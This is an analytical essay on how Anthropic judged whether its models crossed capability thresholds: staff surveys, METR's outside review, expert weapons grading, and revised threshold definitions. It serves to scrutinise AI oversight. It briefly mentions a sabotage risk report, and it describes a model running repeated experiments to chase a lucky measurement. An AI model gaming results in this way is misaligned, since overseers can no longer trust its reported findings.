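The hardest question about Opus 4.6 was whether it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. To answer it, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model could do this with three months of better scaffolding and tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 said it could, but only after contacting the five who had first given more worrying answers.

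In May, METR published *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an outside review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that used this survey. The reviewers graded each problem they found as minor, significant or critical, and rated none as critical.

| Step | Usual panel practice | Opus 4.6 survey | METR's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | About 10 to 15 people | 16 people | Minor |
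| Question | Neutral wording | Heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" | Minor |
| Rating | A probability | Lowest option is "below 50%" | Significant |
| Second look | All judges discuss and rate again | Direct messages to five people | Minor |
| Report | Ratings from every round | One missing answer counted as a "no" | Significant |

Sixteen is a normal number of judges for a panel, but a survey of 16 people is weak evidence of staff opinion in general. Even if all 16 had been chosen at random and had answered "unlikely" from the start, up to 17% of the technical staff could have disagreed.

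Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Claude. This time Anthropic included people from general research and infrastructure, because it thought heavy users might have jobs that are unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged, however, that people who rarely use a model can't judge it well. Educational panels deal with this problem by giving all judges the same training and material. METR recommended that Anthropic at least describe how long participants had used the model and with what access.

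METR objected more strongly to the answer options, because a respondent who saw a 1% chance and one who saw a 49% chance had to choose the same one. As in the contrasting-groups method, the right line depends on how bad each kind of error is, and 50% is right only if both are equally bad. If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as restricting a harmless one, safeguards are worthwhile above 10%. Two invented panels of six judges show what the survey could have concealed:

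| Panel | Judges' probabilities | Median | Judges above 50% | Judges above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 60% | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5%, 12%, 15%, 25%, 40%, 60% | 20% | 1 | 5 |

Anthropic's options would have given the same result for both panels. METR suggested adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting respondents write any percentage.

METR also doubted that staff can accurately judge AI's effect on their work. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. An error in that direction would lead staff to overrate a model, which is the safer mistake here. METR was most sceptical that respondents could predict how much a model they had barely used could improve with better tools.

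Anthropic followed up with the five because several of them had given answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. METR had no reason to think that the company had put strong pressure on them, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

Even without any pressure, contacting only one side biases the count. Suppose 4 of the 16 really think replacement is likely, and a quarter of the people on each side misread the question. One of the 4 then answers "unlikely" and 3 of the other 12 answer "likely", which makes 6 "likely" answers. Clarifying the question with only those 6 people lowers the count to 3, while clarifying it with everyone would give the correct count of 4. A panel avoids this error by having all its judges discuss and rate again.

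One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR wrote that an accurate summary would report 15 answers below 50% and one missing. The difference is small, but readers of the risk report couldn't have discovered it. METR expected Anthropic to correct the text and dropped this objection from a second version of its review.

Even with a better survey, ruling out full automation would not have been enough to show that the risk was very low. AI could speed up progress enormously without replacing a whole research staff, for example by doing all the programming and running all the experiments while people only chose the direction.

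METR nevertheless agreed that it was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Its agreement therefore supports the verdict more than the procedure, because the evidence from public use wasn't available before the release.

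Anthropic had not treated the survey as conclusive either. In February, it conceded on its policy page that to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, it needed assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, although its policy required such a report only for models above the threshold.

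The review process also had a weakness, because Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything, and METR wants future agreements to allow only the redaction of sensitive information.

### One officer's judgement on Mythos Preview

Two months after the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations to clarify the answers would have lowered these numbers, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it didn't hold any. Reporting the raw answers was an improvement, but discounting them because of conversations that never took place brought back some of the old bias.

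The two surveys are hard to compare. Before the follow-ups, 5 of 16 respondents (31%) thought that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher within three months. For Mythos Preview the figure was 4 or 5 of 18 (22% or 28%), depending on whether the four include the one who thought it already could. Mythos Preview was clearly stronger on Anthropic's research tasks, so the share should have risen if the survey measured capability well. With so few respondents, chance could have hidden a real increase. Respondents may also have become stricter about what the job involves.

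For its verdict on Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer rather than on the survey. The officer had talked to employees and observed how they worked with the model. For Opus 4.6, specialist teams had written the assessment, a separate internal team had criticised it, and the officer and the chief executive had made the decision, much as an educational panel advises a board. With Mythos Preview, the main judge also made the decision, so outsiders can't tell how different the verdict would have been with another judge.

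Anthropic considers the officer's judgement well informed but admits that its basis is hard to show to others, because the model does very well on any task precise enough to serve as a test. The company published three examples of failures to illustrate the model's limits. In one, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, including repeated runs of the same code to try for a lucky measurement.

Records like these are good material for a body-of-work panel, but Anthropic found them by searching internal reports of problems. A panel that read only failures would underrate the model. The panel would need a random sample of the model's work, preferably mixed with work by junior researchers, with the names removed.

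### Grades from biology experts

Anthropic's weapons tests come closer to standard setting. For Mythos Preview, more than a dozen experts worked through scenarios with the model and graded its help from 0 to 4. Grade 2 means the model gave specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Grade 3 means its help was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and grade 4 to consulting a world-leading expert.

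Anthropic also said it would treat a median grade of 2 or more as a meaningful sign that a model can help people with basic training make known weapons. The threshold for novel weapons is that at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, give a grade of 4. The median for Mythos Preview was 2. Two biology experts gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. Unlike the staff survey, this exercise had a written description for each grade and a rule for combining the grades.

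Claude Mythos 5.1 had a smaller group of judges. The outside reviewers who questioned its token budget in September noted that the verdict on novel weapons depended heavily on human evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. They also criticised Anthropic for disclosing no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had let outsiders assess a version of the model for other risks.

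A simple calculation shows when the number of experts matters. Suppose a model really is over the line for novel weapons, and each expert independently has a 50% chance of noticing this and giving grade 4. Under the April rule, the group detects the model as follows:

| Experts | Grade 4s needed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 94% |
| 9 | 3 | 91% |
| 3 | 3 | 12.5% |

Reducing a panel from fifteen experts to nine makes little difference, but on a panel of three, every expert would have to give the top grade. Requiring at least three top grades prevents one or two generous judges from causing a false alarm, but makes very small panels likely to miss a dangerous model. A panel of nine could also be misleading if only two or three members know the field where the model is most dangerous. One expert who tested Mythos Preview warned that the model may seem most helpful in unfamiliar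 fields partly because users don't notice its errors there.

### When the definition changes

A panel can only be as clear as the performance standard it applies. In April 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons was the ability to "significantly help" threat actors. The company admitted in the Mythos Preview card that, read very literally, this wording already covered many models, because they make such teams more productive in general. It said it would probably revise the text, and a new version took effect on 26 May. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the current wording:

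| | Until May 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | "Significantly help" | Substitute for scarce expertise |
| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | For example, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities |
| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Point of comparison | Not stated in the definition | What the team could do with the best AI models of 2023 |

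Only perhaps a few hundred specialists worldwide have the relevant expertise. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic said the new wording clarified what it had always meant, and that it believed its earlier arguments for placing models below the threshold still held.

If the two definitions are read literally, a model can meet either one without meeting the other. A model that halves the time an expert team needs to develop a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but can't replace a leading specialist, meets only the old definition. A model that can replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19, meets only the new one.

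Anthropic's account of its intentions is still credible, because its experts' top grade already referred to a world-leading expert in April, before the text changed, and Anthropic was already comparing models with the tools of 2023. The fixed comparison year is a useful addition to the definition because it prevents a series of small improvements from going unnoticed. However, experts now have to imagine what a team could have done with the AI of 2023.

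When an education authority rewrites a performance standard, a panel can apply the old and new versions to the same students' work and compare the results. Anthropic could similarly ask experts to judge one model by both its old and new definitions. It had no new expert judgements for Opus 4.8, the first model it assessed with the new wording. Because the model was no stronger than Mythos Preview, the company ran only automated tests and relied on the earlier findings. This saved scarce expert time, but the new definition was not tested separately.

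The threshold for automated research has changed twice since Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February. The original text, about fitting two years of AI progress into one, could mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity. In April the company specified that it meant progress. The distinction matters because employees reported being about four times as productive with Mythos Preview, so the model might already have crossed a threshold for doubled productivity.

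In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, a normal year brings 3 times as much computing power and makes algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a combined factor of 9. A year at double the pace makes two normal years' progress, so the factor is 9 × 9 = 81 rather than 18.

The July revision dealt with a subtler case, in which progress without AI would fall to half its old pace and AI's help brings it back to normal. AI has then doubled the pace from what it would otherwise have been, but Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed. The company wants to detect the start of a feedback loop, and argues that a steady overall pace may just stay steady. A critic could reply that AI's contribution is already large, and that progress would jump if whatever was slowing it, such as a chip shortage, disappeared.

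Each of these three revisions ruled out an interpretation that would have made a threshold easier to cross, although the new weapons definition also covers less deadly weapons than the old one did. This pattern doesn't prove that the company was protecting its products, because people tend to notice an ambiguity only when a model comes close enough to the threshold for it to matter. But readers of a verdict can't distinguish an honest clarification from an adjustment like the one Georgia made when too few teachers passed.

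Anthropic keeps a good public record of its policy, including old versions and a dated list of changes. Its board approves revisions in consultation with a separate trust the company set up. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who propose the revisions, also decide whether the models are safe enough. A simple precaution would be to freeze the wording when testing of a model begins and, if the text changes before release, to report the verdict under both versions.

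### Fixed lines or an overall assessment

Under Anthropic's earlier policies, crossing a threshold committed the company to specific safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite weakened this link. Anthropic must still state whether a model has crossed each threshold, but the emphasis is now on an overall risk assessment that considers the model's tendencies and the safeguards already in place. The company publishes these assessments in risk reports every three to six months.

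In October 2024, Anthropic dropped a requirement to use tests specified in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer between a tested model and a threshold, arguing that the science couldn't support such a precise margin.

There are good reasons to move away from binary thresholds. Shepard's point about examinees on either side of a cut score applies to models too. A capable model with strong safeguards may also pose less risk than a weaker model without them, and a fixed line can suggest precision that the evidence lacks. According to a summary of the rewrite by the news site AiNews, Anthropic acknowledged growing uncertainty in measuring its thresholds, particularly in biology.

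Anthropic also had a competitive reason. If the company paused at a line while less careful developers continued, the world might end up less safe. Its policy therefore separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, although people could easily have got the impression that it had bound itself.

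In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, staff at the research organisation GovAI were cautiously positive. They preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. They valued the new risk reports but noted that these still depend largely on the company's own account. They also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

The case for fixed lines depends on who makes the judgement. A company that has announced a line in advance has to cross it or move it in public. If it makes an overall assessment instead, it can give slightly more weight to reassuring evidence, and outsiders will struggle to show that anything has changed. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately judge these assessments. A fixed line also allows people without access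 to the company's private evidence to check at least part of the verdict.

Outside review could make up for the loss of fixed lines, but Anthropic requires it only when the company has concluded that a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the published report omits information that an outside researcher would need. Outsiders would be most useful in checking a decision that a model does not cross the threshold, and Anthropic does not require review in that case. The trust can also request a review, but it had not done so for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026).

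Other developers have kept more explicit levels. In the 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches "High" capability, and during development for one that reaches "Critical". Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" for a similar purpose. These levels are still written descriptions, so people have to judge whether a model fits them.

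Regulators have also kept thresholds, but mostly let companies define them. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice are expected to set measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, or to justify another criterion. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. Anthropic covers legal definitions in a separate compliance document, where catastrophic risk includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage.

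The two approaches can also be combined, with a line that triggers a review but doesn't determine its result. A developer could commit to convening a panel with outside members whenever a model passes a stated score, or whenever a fifth of the surveyed staff put the chance of a dangerous capability above 10%. The panel would weigh all the evidence, including the safeguards, before the company decided. The company could still reject the panel's advice, but it couldn't avoid an outside review by first concluding that the model was harmless.
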